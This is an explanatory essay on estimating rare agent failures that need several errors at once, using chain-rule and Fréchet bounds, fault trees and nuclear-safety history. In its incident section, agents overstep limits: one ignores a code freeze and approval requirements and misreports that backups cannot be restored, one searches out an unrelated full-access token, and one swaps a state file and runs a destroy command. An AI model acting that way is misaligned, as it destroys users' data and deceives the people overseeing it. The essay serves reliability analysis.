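# Estimating how often AI agents suffer rare failures that need several mistakes to coincide

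## How error rates combine when several mistakes must coincide

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's control panel, to complete a task over many steps. A run is one complete attempt at a task, with every action and observation in order. Agents make ordinary mistakes fairly often, but most do little harm because something else prevents it, such as a missing permission or a person who refuses approval. A conjunctive failure is one that happens only if several errors occur in the same run. Such failures can be so rare that no practical amount of testing would produce one, but a company with enough runs will eventually see them. Evaluators therefore try to calculate their frequency, or at least an upper bound on it, from things they can measure.

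In this invented example, a company asks an agent to find and delete leftover test databases. In 1 run in 20, the agent mistakes the production system, which serves real customers, for a test system. In 1 run in 10, it has a credential that permits far more than the job requires. In 1 run in 20, it doesn't ask a person to confirm when it should. In 1 run in 50, the backups are unusable. The company can survive any one of these problems, but if all four coincide, it permanently loses its customers' data.

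Each of the four numbers is a component error rate, which is how often one particular mistake or safeguard failure occurs, measured on its own. A few thousand runs and some auditing would be enough to estimate all four, but it is hard to work out the rate of the disaster from them.

### Multiplying the rates

The obvious thing to do is multiply:

1/20 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/200,000

Multiplying the error rates gives 5 disasters in a million runs, which is correct if the errors are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of another. An agent that has mistaken production for test would then skip confirmation in 1 run in 20, as often as any other agent. With more than two errors, each must also be independent of combinations of the others. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, consider the events "first coin heads", "second coin heads" and "the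 coins match". Any two of these events are independent, but all three occur together in a quarter of tosses, while the product of their rates is an eighth.

Without independence, the calculation needs conditional rates. A conditional rate is how often an error occurs among runs in which stated earlier errors have already occurred. Write W for the wrong system, S for the skipped confirmation, C for the over-broad credential and U for the unusable backups, and write P(S | W) for the rate of skipped confirmations among wrong-system runs. Then:

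P(W and S and C and U) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(C | W and S) × P(U | W and S and C)

This is the chain rule, which always holds because it only counts runs. If the agent has the wrong system in 50,000 of a million runs, it also skips confirmation in some fraction of those 50,000. It has the over-broad credential in some fraction of the runs that remain, and the backups are unusable in some fraction of those. The number of runs left is the number of disasters.

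The simple product assumes only that each of the three conditional rates equals the plain rate for the same error. In the example, none of these three assumptions looks safe. An agent that believes it is on a test system has less reason to ask for confirmation. A narrow credential would often have kept the agent out of production, so broad credentials will be more common in wrong-system runs than in runs overall. Even the backups, which don't depend on what the agent believes, may be worse at companies that hand out broad credentials.

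Suppose wrong-system runs skip confirmation 1 time in 10, half of the runs with both errors also have the over-broad credential, and the backups fail at their usual rate of 1 in 50. The chain rule then gives 50 disasters per million runs, ten times the product of the four separate error rates. If the credential also lets the agent delete the backups, the chance of backup failure in these runs rises towards 1, and the disaster rate approaches 2,500 per million. The overall rate of each of the four errors can stay the same in both cases.

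Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents' failures are far from independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran two agents in a handoff, both using the same language model, on 6,000 retail and financial tasks that fixed code could score. On 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did. The agents passed roughly 61% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, both would have failed on only about a quarter of those tasks. The 90% figure doesn't carry over to the cleanup example, because the experiment compared two agents failing at related work, while the cleanup example needs four different kinds of error in one run. Still, the result makes it hard to defend independence as a harmless default assumption.

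Multiplying the separate rates can also give too pessimistic an estimate when a system needs every part to work. *Position* (2026), a paper on safety architectures for language-model agents, uses illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for a caregiving robot's three protective layers. Multiplying these gives a 78.7% chance that all three succeed. But in this example each layer is more likely to succeed when the earlier ones have, and the chain rule, which uses those conditional rates, gives 85.7%. When errors cluster together, more runs have no errors, so the product underestimates the reliability of a system that any single error can break. The same clustering makes the product underestimate how often a failure occurs if it needs all the errors at once.

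Some researchers still defend the product of the error rates as a starting guess. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an AI's proposed action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If the feature behind each one is active on 1 input in 100, multiplication gives a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. The argument for multiplying is that billions of samples might contain no failure, while an estimate built from the system's structure can still give a rate. The center calls this approach a presumption of independence. It also reports that its methods have not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws from an altered system that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration.

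Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) take the opposite view in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. They list universal independence first among the myths held by risk analysts, and add that a lack of evidence about dependence doesn't justify assuming there is none. This seems right for conjunctive failures. Suppose that one input in a trillion switches on all 20 features through some shared cause nobody noticed. The true rate is then at least 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times the estimate. When an analyst multiplies many small rates, the result is reassuring almost entirely because the analyst assumed independence.

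### Bounds that need no assumption

The joint rate is at most the smallest single rate, however the errors depend on each other. Every disaster in the cleanup example is also a run with unusable backups, so disasters can't be more frequent than unusable backups.

There is a floor too. A run that escapes disaster must lack at least one of the n errors. The share of runs lacking a particular error is 1 minus its rate, and adding up those shares counts every escaping run at least once. Escapes therefore make up at most n minus the sum of the rates, and disasters make up at least the sum of the rates minus (n − 1). If that number is negative, the floor is zero. Together:

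max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n errors) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet bounds. Ferson and colleagues note that George Boole knew at least the rule for conjunctions in 1854, and that Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten the bounds without information about how the events depend on each other.

The four rates in the example add up to 0.22, and subtracting 3 leaves a negative number, so the floor is zero. The ceiling is 1 in 50, or 20,000 disasters in a million runs, which is 4,000 times the product. Either extreme is possible given only the four rates. Every run with unusable backups might also contain the other three errors, or all four might never occur in the same run.

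A gap that wide does little to help someone decide whether to deploy. The lower bound is especially unhelpful for rare errors, because it stays at zero until the average rate of the n errors passes 1 − 1/n, which is three quarters for four errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues run into the same problem when they try to guarantee success. If four components each work 75% of the time, the guaranteed rate of all four working is zero. Even so, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, tells evaluators to use the Fréchet bounds for a pair of safeguards unless they have shown that the safeguards fail independently. For safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time, evaluators would report a joint failure rate between 0 and 10%, whereas multiplying the two rates would give 2%.

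Knowing the direction of the dependence helps a little. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components with a shared history of manufacture and repair, where an analyst may be confident that one failure never makes another less likely. If an evaluator can argue this for each step of the chain rule, no conditional rate falls below its plain rate, so the product of the plain rates is the best case. The cleanup disaster then happens between 5 and 20,000 times in a million runs. The argument needs checking, because a platform that demanded a second confirmation whenever a credential was broad would make C and S less likely to occur together, and the true rate could fall below the product.

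### Measuring part of the combination

The evaluator can lower the ceiling by measuring how often some of the errors occur together. Suppose the agent both picks the wrong system and skips the confirmation in 1 run in 200. Every disaster requires both errors, so the disaster happens in at most 1 run in 200, or 5,000 in a million. This limit holds regardless of how often the credential and backup errors occur. The same reasoning applies to any of the six pairs and four triples that four errors can form, and the lowest rate among them is the best ceiling of this kind.

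The ceiling has to allow for sampling error in the measured rates. If the evaluator sees the pair 10 times in 2,000 runs, the estimated rate is 1 in 200, or 5,000 in a million, but the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 118. The ceiling with 95% confidence is therefore about 8,500 in a million.

Pair rates can also raise the minimum rate for all three errors above zero. Suppose 96% of wrong-system runs have the over-broad credential and 10% of wrong-system runs skip confirmation. Only 4% of wrong-system runs lack the credential, so at least 6% must have both other errors. Wrong-system runs are 1 in 20 of all runs, so at least 3 runs in 1,000 combine all three errors.

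Doing this by hand gets complicated with more errors, so Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear program. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. Among all the ways to assign probabilities to these patterns that fit the measured rates, allowing for sampling error, the program finds the one with the lowest chance of overall success. On 717 tasks from a four-agent system, the rates for single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four agents succeed together at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the rates for the four groups of three raised this minimum to 41.2% and narrowed the range of possible values by 85.7%.

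A standard statistical model of dependence fitted to single and pair success rates can give the wrong rate for three components succeeding together, because those rates don't determine it. One paper gives an example in which three components each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A common model estimates that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but a system with the same single and pair rates can have a true figure of 33.0%. Collecting more data on singles and pairs can't distinguish the two cases. It only narrows the error bars around 39.2%, which eventually exclude the true figure of 33.0%.

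### What plain sampling can show

The alternative is plain sampling, which means running the system as it is and counting failures. For rare disasters the count will usually be zero, but that is still evidence about the failure rate.

If each run independently has probability p of disaster, the chance of no disasters in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n runs without a disaster would have only a 5% chance. Solving gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for more than 30 patients. *R-BED* gives the exact counts for AI evaluation, where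 29 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound below 1 in 10, 299 put it below 1 in 100, and 2,995 put it below 1 in 1,000.

Confirming that the disaster rate is no higher than 5 in a million takes about 600,000 runs without a disaster. A system whose true rate is exactly 5 in a million has only a 5% chance of passing that test. A system would need a true rate of about 1.2 in a million to have even odds of passing.

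By the 3/n rule, about 150 clean runs put the disaster rate below 1 in 50, the same ceiling that the Fréchet bound gave from four component error rates. About 600 clean runs match the ceiling from the pair. If an evaluator can score complete runs for the disaster itself, counting disasters never gives a worse ceiling than counting pairs in the same runs, because there can't be more disasters than pairs. Bounds from components are useful when the evaluator can't observe the whole combination. For example, a test environment may have no real backups, and nobody wants to let the deletion go ahead on a live system.

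Smaller tests can be judged by the method in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which compares how probable a clean result would be under a risky hypothesis and under a safe one. In the cleanup example, these might be the 50 in a million from the chain rule and the 5 in a million from multiplying the error rates as if they were independent. The chance of 10,000 clean runs is 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one, so that result should shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.6. A tenfold shift takes about 51,000 clean runs. So 10,000 clean runs, already a large evaluation for an agent, can't really settle whether the independence assumption was out by a factor of ten.

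These counts assume that runs are independent. Evaluators often build many test cases from a few templates, and runs from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction, which Kaur treats as a rough guide, divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10 runs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 600,000 runs provide about as much information as 316,000 independent ones.

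More runs won't help if the tests differ from deployment in a way that affects the failure. Kaur points out that a clean result limits the failure rate only for the kind of inputs tested, and puts no limit on the rate in deployment without an argument linking those inputs to the ones seen there. This matters a lot for conjunctive failures, because some of the errors are in the agent's environment. If every test environment issues a narrow credential, the cleanup disaster can't occur in testing, and ten million clean runs would provide no evidence about the failure rate for customers with broad credentials.

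Estimating the failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. If the true rate is p, the rate observed in n runs has a relative error of √((1 − p)/(np)). *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) derives from this that a relative error of δ requires about 1/(pδ²) runs, so a 10% error requires about 100/p. This is because a count of rare events typically varies by about its own square root, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 5 in a million, that takes 20 million runs, or about 380 years of agent time if each run takes ten minutes. *Safe Start* (2026) identifies the same problem with the plain sample proportion, which requires an extremely large sample when p is tiny.

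### From rates per run to expected failures

A failure rate per run is hard to judge without knowing how many runs there will be, because the expected number of failures is the rate times the number of runs. For a million cleanup runs, the invented figures give the following expected numbers of failures.

| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Joint rate | Expected disasters in a million runs | Clean runs needed to confirm it at 95% |
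|---|---|---|---|
| Four single rates, with independence | 5 in a million | 5 | about 600,000 |
| The invented conditional rates | 50 in a million | 50 | about 60,000 |
| The measured pair, no assumption | at most 1 in 200 | at most 5,000 | about 600 |
| Four single rates, no assumption | at most 1 in 50 | at most 20,000 | about 150 |

Even the most favourable row may not be acceptable. If the runs are independent, five expected disasters in a million runs means a more than 99% chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) argues that rare worst-case behaviour will occur once people query models billions of times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents, arguing that with more than a billion users running them continuously, a failure with a probability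 of one in a billion could still happen many times.

Whether the runs are independent affects how the lost databases are spread across runs, but not their expected number. An average of five per million runs could mean about five in every million. It could also mean none in the first nine million runs and fifty in the next million, because one faulty template gave every customer's agent the same credential.

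## A deleted production database, drawn as a fault tree

In July 2025, an AI agent on a real project made several of the mistakes in the cleanup example. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from users' descriptions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr said the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. It also said the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands on the live data.

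Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms, but Lemkin had assumed that his development version of the app had its own. He had also instructed the agent to observe a code freeze, but nothing in the platform enforced it. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin questioned the agent and got an admission that it had run unauthorized commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

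The backups worked, although the agent told Lemkin that they wouldn't and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July saying that the rollback had succeeded. Replit's databases ran on Neon, a service that tracks every change to the data and typically keeps up to seven days of history, according to *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), published two months before the deletion. That history probably let Replit restore the database to its state before the deletion.

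### Deletions that reached the backups

Two companies in 2026 had less protection. In February, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*). He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and records them in a state file. He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied over the old file so that the agent could compare them with the originals. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran Terraform's destroy command. The old file listed the production system of DataTalks.Club, a course platform with two and a half years of student work, so Terraform deleted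 all of it.

The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in a similar way. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it found that a credential didn't match. It searched for another and found an API token, a credential that lets one program send commands to another, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Railway's API didn't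 require confirmation, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy that Crane could still reach was three months old.

Railway recovered the data within days. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps offsite copies for disasters, but he doesn't say whether the recovered data came from one. He adds that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately.

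### Building the tree

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into simpler events. The analyst starts with the failure, called the top event, and works out what would directly cause it. In the cleanup example, the top event is that a run permanently destroys the customers' data. This happens only if the agent deletes the production data and nobody can restore it. Both conditions are necessary, so an AND gate joins them. Where any one of several events would be enough, the analyst uses an OR gate.

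The analyst then repeats the question for each of these events. The deletion happens if the agent is acting on the wrong system (W), holds an over-broad credential (C) and skips the confirmation (S), so these three conditions form another AND gate. Restoring the data fails if the backups are unusable (U). The analyst stops at events whose rates somebody could plausibly estimate, which are called basic events.

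A cut set is a set of basic events that together suffice for the top event. It is minimal if dropping any one event would leave the others insufficient. The tree so far has a single minimal cut set, {W, C, S, U}. If the events are independent and have the rates from the cleanup example, its probability is 5 in a million. This is the same product as before, so the tree has not yet added anything to the estimate.

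It becomes useful once the backups can fail in a second way. Suppose that in 30% of deployments the over-broad credential can also delete the backups, and that the deletion then takes them too, as it did at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Call this condition R. The tree now looks like this:

```
Customers' data permanently lost (AND)
├── Agent deletes the production data (AND)
│   ├── W: agent has the wrong system
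│   ├── C: credential is over-broad
│   └── S: agent skips the confirmation
└── Nobody can restore the data (OR)
    ├── U: backups are unusable
    └── Deletion takes the backups too (AND)
        ├── C: credential is over-broad
        └── R: that credential reaches the backups
```

C appears twice, because the same credential opens the database and the backups. To find the cut sets, the analyst writes AND as multiplication and OR as addition:

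top event = W·C·S·(U + C·R) = W·C·S·U + W·C·C·S·R

Requiring C twice is the same as requiring it once, so C·C reduces to C. The minimal cut sets are {W, C, S, U} and {W, C, S, R}. Their probabilities are 5 in a million and 75 in a million, which add up to 80 in a million.

This sum is slightly too high because it counts a run twice if the backups were both unusable and within the credential's reach. Such runs make up 1.5 in a million, and subtracting them leaves 78.5, or about 79. Analysts usually leave the overlap in, which they call the rare-event approximation. A large tree can have thousands of cut sets, the overlaps between them are tiny when the events are rare, and the plain sum is never below the true probability of the paths in the tree.

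Any run that deletes the production data already has the over-broad credential, so the backups are also gone in 31.4% of those runs. That figure combines the 30% of deployments where the credential reaches the backups with the 2% of backups that are unusable anyway, allowing for overlap. Working up the tree one gate at a time gives a much lower answer because it counts the credential twice. It multiplies the 30% by the 10% of runs in which the credential is over-broad, which gives 3%, and including the unusable backups raises this to 4.94%. It then applies the 4.94% to the 250 runs per million in which the first three errors coincide, which gives about 12, but those runs already have the over-broad credential.

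The rise from 5 to 79 happened because two barriers that looked separate depended on one credential. The agent's behaviour and the quality of the backups stayed the same. Nuclear engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes that they can't list one by one, but an analyst who knows the shared cause can add it to the tree directly.

The figure of 79 in a million is also an average that no actual company has. The rate is 5 in a million where the credential can't reach the backups and 250 in a million where it can. A company can find out which group it belongs to by reading its permission settings, without testing the agent.

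### Ranking the events

Importance measures show which events contribute most to the top event's probability. A common one, Fussell–Vesely importance, is the share of that probability that comes from cut sets containing a given event.

| Basic event | Fussell–Vesely importance | Disasters per million runs if the event never happened |
|---|---|---|
| W: wrong system | 100% | 0 |
| C: over-broad credential | 100% | 0 |
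| S: skipped confirmation | 100% | 0 |
| R: credential reaches the backups | 96% | 5 |
| U: backups unusable | 6% | 75 |

The last two shares add up to more than 100% because some disasters involve both events. Over a million runs, making the backups perfectly reliable would cut the expected disasters from 79 to 75. Moving the existing backups out of the credential's reach, without making them any more reliable, would cut the number to 5. Grigorev's repairs, which included backups that Terraform doesn't manage, made this second kind of change.

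W, C and S tie because every path needs all three. Birnbaum importance, the disaster rate when an event is certain minus the rate when it is impossible, separates them a little. It measures how much depends on the barrier staying in place. For S, it is 1,570 in a million. The case where S is certain is realistic, because users often switch confirmations off. Grigorev's own timeline attributes the deletion to a Terraform command that ran with automatic approval.

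### Where the rates come from

A company can measure some of these rates well. It can measure C and R by listing the permissions of every credential, and U by trying to restore its backups. Grigorev now has a nightly job that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it, and a year of results would give a decent estimate of U.

Even an event that looks like a fixed property of the deployment can depend on the agent. PocketOS didn't give its agent the token that allowed the deletion. The agent searched for a token during the staging job and found that one. An audit of the credentials that companies issue to agents would have missed it, so C should cover every credential that the agent could find. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full authority, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the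 right choice obvious. If Crane is right, C was close to certain for any Railway customer who had left a token where an agent could find it.

Incident reports can't supply the rates, because they record three deletions but not how many million runs went fine. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses incident narratives only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. Collections of software faults have the same limit. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects into 34 types, and traces 28% of the faults to mismatched data formats. That figure is a share of the faults that developers reported, so it's compatible with almost any rate per run. Such a list is still useful for finding basic events that an analyst has forgotten.

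Rates also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a change to a prompt, model or tool can invalidate the evidence from the previous configuration. Replit's recovery system has already changed since 2025, when a checkpoint rollback covered the single shared database. According to Replit's current documentation, it restores only the development database, and production data needs a different recovery method. Someone who reused the 2025 tree would wrongly count checkpoint rollback as a protection for production data.

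The probabilities of the agent's own errors, W and S, are the hardest to estimate. Suppose the agent skips a required confirmation in 1 in 20 benchmark runs. The fault tree should use the skip rate among runs in which the agent already has the wrong system. If the agent skips half of its confirmations in those runs and 2.6% in all the others, the overall skip rate will still be 1 in 20, but the disaster rate will be 785 in a million instead of 79.

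A gap like this is likely because, in all three incidents, something had already gone wrong before the deletion. Replit's agent had just seen empty query results, and the PocketOS agent had a credential that didn't work. Grigorev's agent had reported that it couldn't finish the job with Amazon's command-line tool, and proposed Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way. An agent may resort to a drastic fix in such situations, and a benchmark task that starts from a tidy environment leaves them out.

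An evaluator can get a closer estimate by starting test runs after the first mistake. For example, the evaluator could label a copy of the production system as a test system and count how often the agent skips confirmation. If the true rate is about half, 400 runs would measure it to within 5 percentage points. But an agent misled by a false label may behave differently from one that overlooked a correct label. The second agent has already failed to check carefully and may do so again.

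### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in systems that rely on software, thinks better rates wouldn't fix the main problem. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that models built from chains of events focus on components that failed, so they miss accidents in which all the components worked as their designers intended but interacted dangerously. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Investigators think the landing legs produced brief false touchdown signals as they unfolded, which was normal for that kind of leg. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its requirements implied it should, and shut down the engines too early.

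The DataTalks.Club deletion fits this description well. Terraform destroyed what its state file listed, and Amazon's systems deleted the backups, as the request specified. The agent argued that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, which seemed logical to Grigorev at the time. An analyst who listed the ways each component might break could easily have left this path out of the tree. Pan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it.

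Fault-tree practitioners can reply that a basic event doesn't have to be a broken part. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1981, distinguishes failures from faults. If a relay closes properly but at the wrong time because something upstream gave it the wrong command, the relay hasn't failed, but its closing is a fault and belongs in the tree. By that standard, "the state file describes production" is a valid basic event.

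In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) take this further for driving automation, dealing with hazards that come from inadequate specifications or limited performance rather than malfunctions. A car whose object detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame can brake harder a moment later, but it will crash if the detector keeps missing the obstacle during the approach. They therefore use patterns of errors over time as the nodes of the fault tree. They start from a dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle and work backwards through a model of the system to the error patterns that would produce it. When the exact pattern is too complicated to derive, they substitute a broader one that includes it. For an agent, a node might be "the agent meets an obstacle and retries with a more powerful tool", which describes two of the three deletions better than any single error does.

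This answers part of the objection, because it shows that a fault tree can include unsafe interactions, but somebody still has to think of them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive theirs from a model of the car and the road, and nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent might do with a command line. I doubt that many analysts would have predicted the path in which an agent unpacks an archive and swaps one state file for another. In Leveson's own method, STPA, analysts start from the commands that a controller can give and ask when each would be dangerous. This leads fairly directly to "a destroy command while the state file describes production". It seems sensible to use STPA to look for paths and a fault tree to work out how they combine.

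Leveson also criticizes risk estimates that assign probabilities to chains of events, partly because software doesn't wear out at random as a pump does. This criticism applies less to AI agents, because the same agent can act differently on two attempts at the same task and so has an error rate on that task. The criticism still holds in part, since that rate depends heavily on the task and on the state of the run.

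### What an incomplete tree establishes

Leaving out a path makes the estimate too low. The 79 in a million covers only two paths, and we can't calculate the rate of paths that nobody has listed. An incomplete tree is therefore much better at showing that a system is too dangerous than at showing that it's safe. If a company can tolerate 50 disasters in a million runs, the system already fails, and finding more paths won't change that. If the company can tolerate 100, the system might still fail, because unlisted paths could push the total over the limit.

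The tree above leaves out a barrier, which has the opposite effect. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both lost the backups they could reach, but got their data back because their cloud providers could recover it. The loss is permanent only if the provider can't recover the data either. Nobody knows how often that happens, but the rate isn't zero. Another Railway customer's volume disappeared on 13 April 2026, and an employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. So the 79 is an estimate of how often a company loses everything it could restore by itself, whether or not the provider can recover the data.

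Checking whether a listed path really leads to data loss takes far less work than measuring how often it occurs. An evaluator can copy the system, set up all four events in the copy and see whether the data can still be recovered. Grigorev would have learned from one such test that deleting his database also deleted the backups.

The comparison between R and U is also more reliable than the total. Both paths contain W, C and S, so if those three coincide ten times as often as the analyst assumed, both paths become ten times as likely and R still accounts for 96% of the disasters. This holds as long as R and U keep their usual rates in those runs. The tree can then help someone decide whether to improve the backups or move them, even if its total is badly wrong.

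The tree also helps before anyone has measured a rate. A company can cross out the events that are already true in its own deployment and see which remain. At PocketOS, a token with full access was stored in a file and could also delete the backups, so C and R were already true. That left W and S, both mistakes by the same agent in the same run. At the cleanup example's rates, the two would coincide in 1 run in 400 even if they were independent. About 1,200 runs without the failure in a copy of that deployment would be enough to bound the rate below 1 in 400, so a failure that is too rare to test for across all companies may be easy to test for at the most exposed ones.

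## Nuclear reactors and failures with a common cause

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the early 1970s. A core melt, in which reactor fuel overheats until it melts, normally requires several safety systems to fail together. Standard water-cooled power reactors in the US had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. From that record, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67 per reactor per year, which is far too high to reassure people living near a plant.

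The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, tried to calculate the rate instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the three-year study. His team drew event trees, which start from an initial failure such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They then built a fault tree for each system and filled it in with failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, and error rates for operators and maintenance crews. This let them calculate a failure rate even for systems that had never failed completely.

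Adding up all the paths gave about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for a country with 100 reactors. This estimated rate is about 300 times lower than the limit from the operating record, and the whole difference depends on the model.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final study came out, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were resealing a hole where cables passed through a wall. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), they used a candle to check for air leaks, and the temporary seal caught fire. The fire spread along the cables that powered and controlled the safety systems and their backups. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that it disabled all the emergency core cooling systems for one reactor and most of those for a second.

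These systems were separate on paper, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire, started by a candle, to reach them. This was partly because the plant had broken the rules on cable separation. An analyst who multiplied the systems' individual failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance that they would fail together.

The operators kept the core covered with water by using a pump meant for the control rods, and they repaired the pressure-relief valves in time. Rasmussen's team added a fire of this kind to the final version of their study. The addition made no significant difference to the results, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

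### What the Lewis review accepted

Critics weren't satisfied, and in 1977 the commission asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended that the commission use it more. They thought it was good at finding and ranking accident paths. But they couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, partly because of poor data, weak statistics and its treatment of common causes.

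Their harshest criticism concerned a calculation for three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail together about 1 time in a trillion. Rasmussen's team took this as the lower limit. For the upper limit, they assumed a 1% chance that all three rods fail whenever one does, which gives 1 in a million. They took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two limits, and got 1 in a billion.

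Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower limit is absurdly low, yet it makes the answer 1,000 times smaller than the upper limit. An ordinary average of the two limits would have been about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the study's figure. The choice of average affected the result much more than the experts' knowledge of control rods did.

The review preferred an estimate that the commission's staff had made from operating experience. Testers had found the whole shutdown system inoperable only once in 659 reactor-years, at a US-designed reactor in Germany. This single case is weak evidence, but it directly concerns the joint failure. If tests were monthly, the fault would have lasted about two weeks. The staff's method then gives a failure rate of about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate.

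Where even that is missing, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to report bounds rather than a single number. They also thought the best protection against failures with a common cause was to deal with the events that start them, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, because engineers can list most of these. The industry's later rules followed this approach. Plants had to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet apart or put fire barriers between them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

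In January 1979, the commission's chairman told Congress that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the method to compare accident paths.

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The Rasmussen study had listed unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and the Lewis panel had complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers therefore proved useful, even though the commission had disowned its estimate of the total risk.

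### The beta-factor model

The upper limit for the control rods, where a fixed share of failures strikes every rod, is close to what engineers call the beta-factor model. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, each of which fails with probability Q when needed. The model assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The remaining failures are independent. Both pumps then fail with probability

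βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance that a common cause disables both pumps, and the second is the chance that both fail separately. If Q is 1 in 100 and β is 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 10.8 in 10,000. Treating the failures as independent gives 1 in 10,000, so a common cause that accounts for only a tenth of each pump's failures makes the joint failure about 11 times as likely.

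Adding a third pump hardly helps if the common cause disables it too. The joint failure rate falls only from 1.08 to 1.00 in 1,000, whereas it would be 1 in a million if all three pumps failed independently. Once a system has some redundancy, engineers gain more by reducing β than by adding pumps, for example by putting the pumps in different rooms or buying them from different manufacturers.

To estimate β, analysts count past failures. If one pump failed alone in n₁ events and both failed from a shared cause in n₂ events, then

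β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

With 90 single failures and 5 double ones, β is 10/100, or 0.1. But five is a small count, with a 95% range of about 1.6 to 11.7, so β could be from about 0.03 to 0.21.

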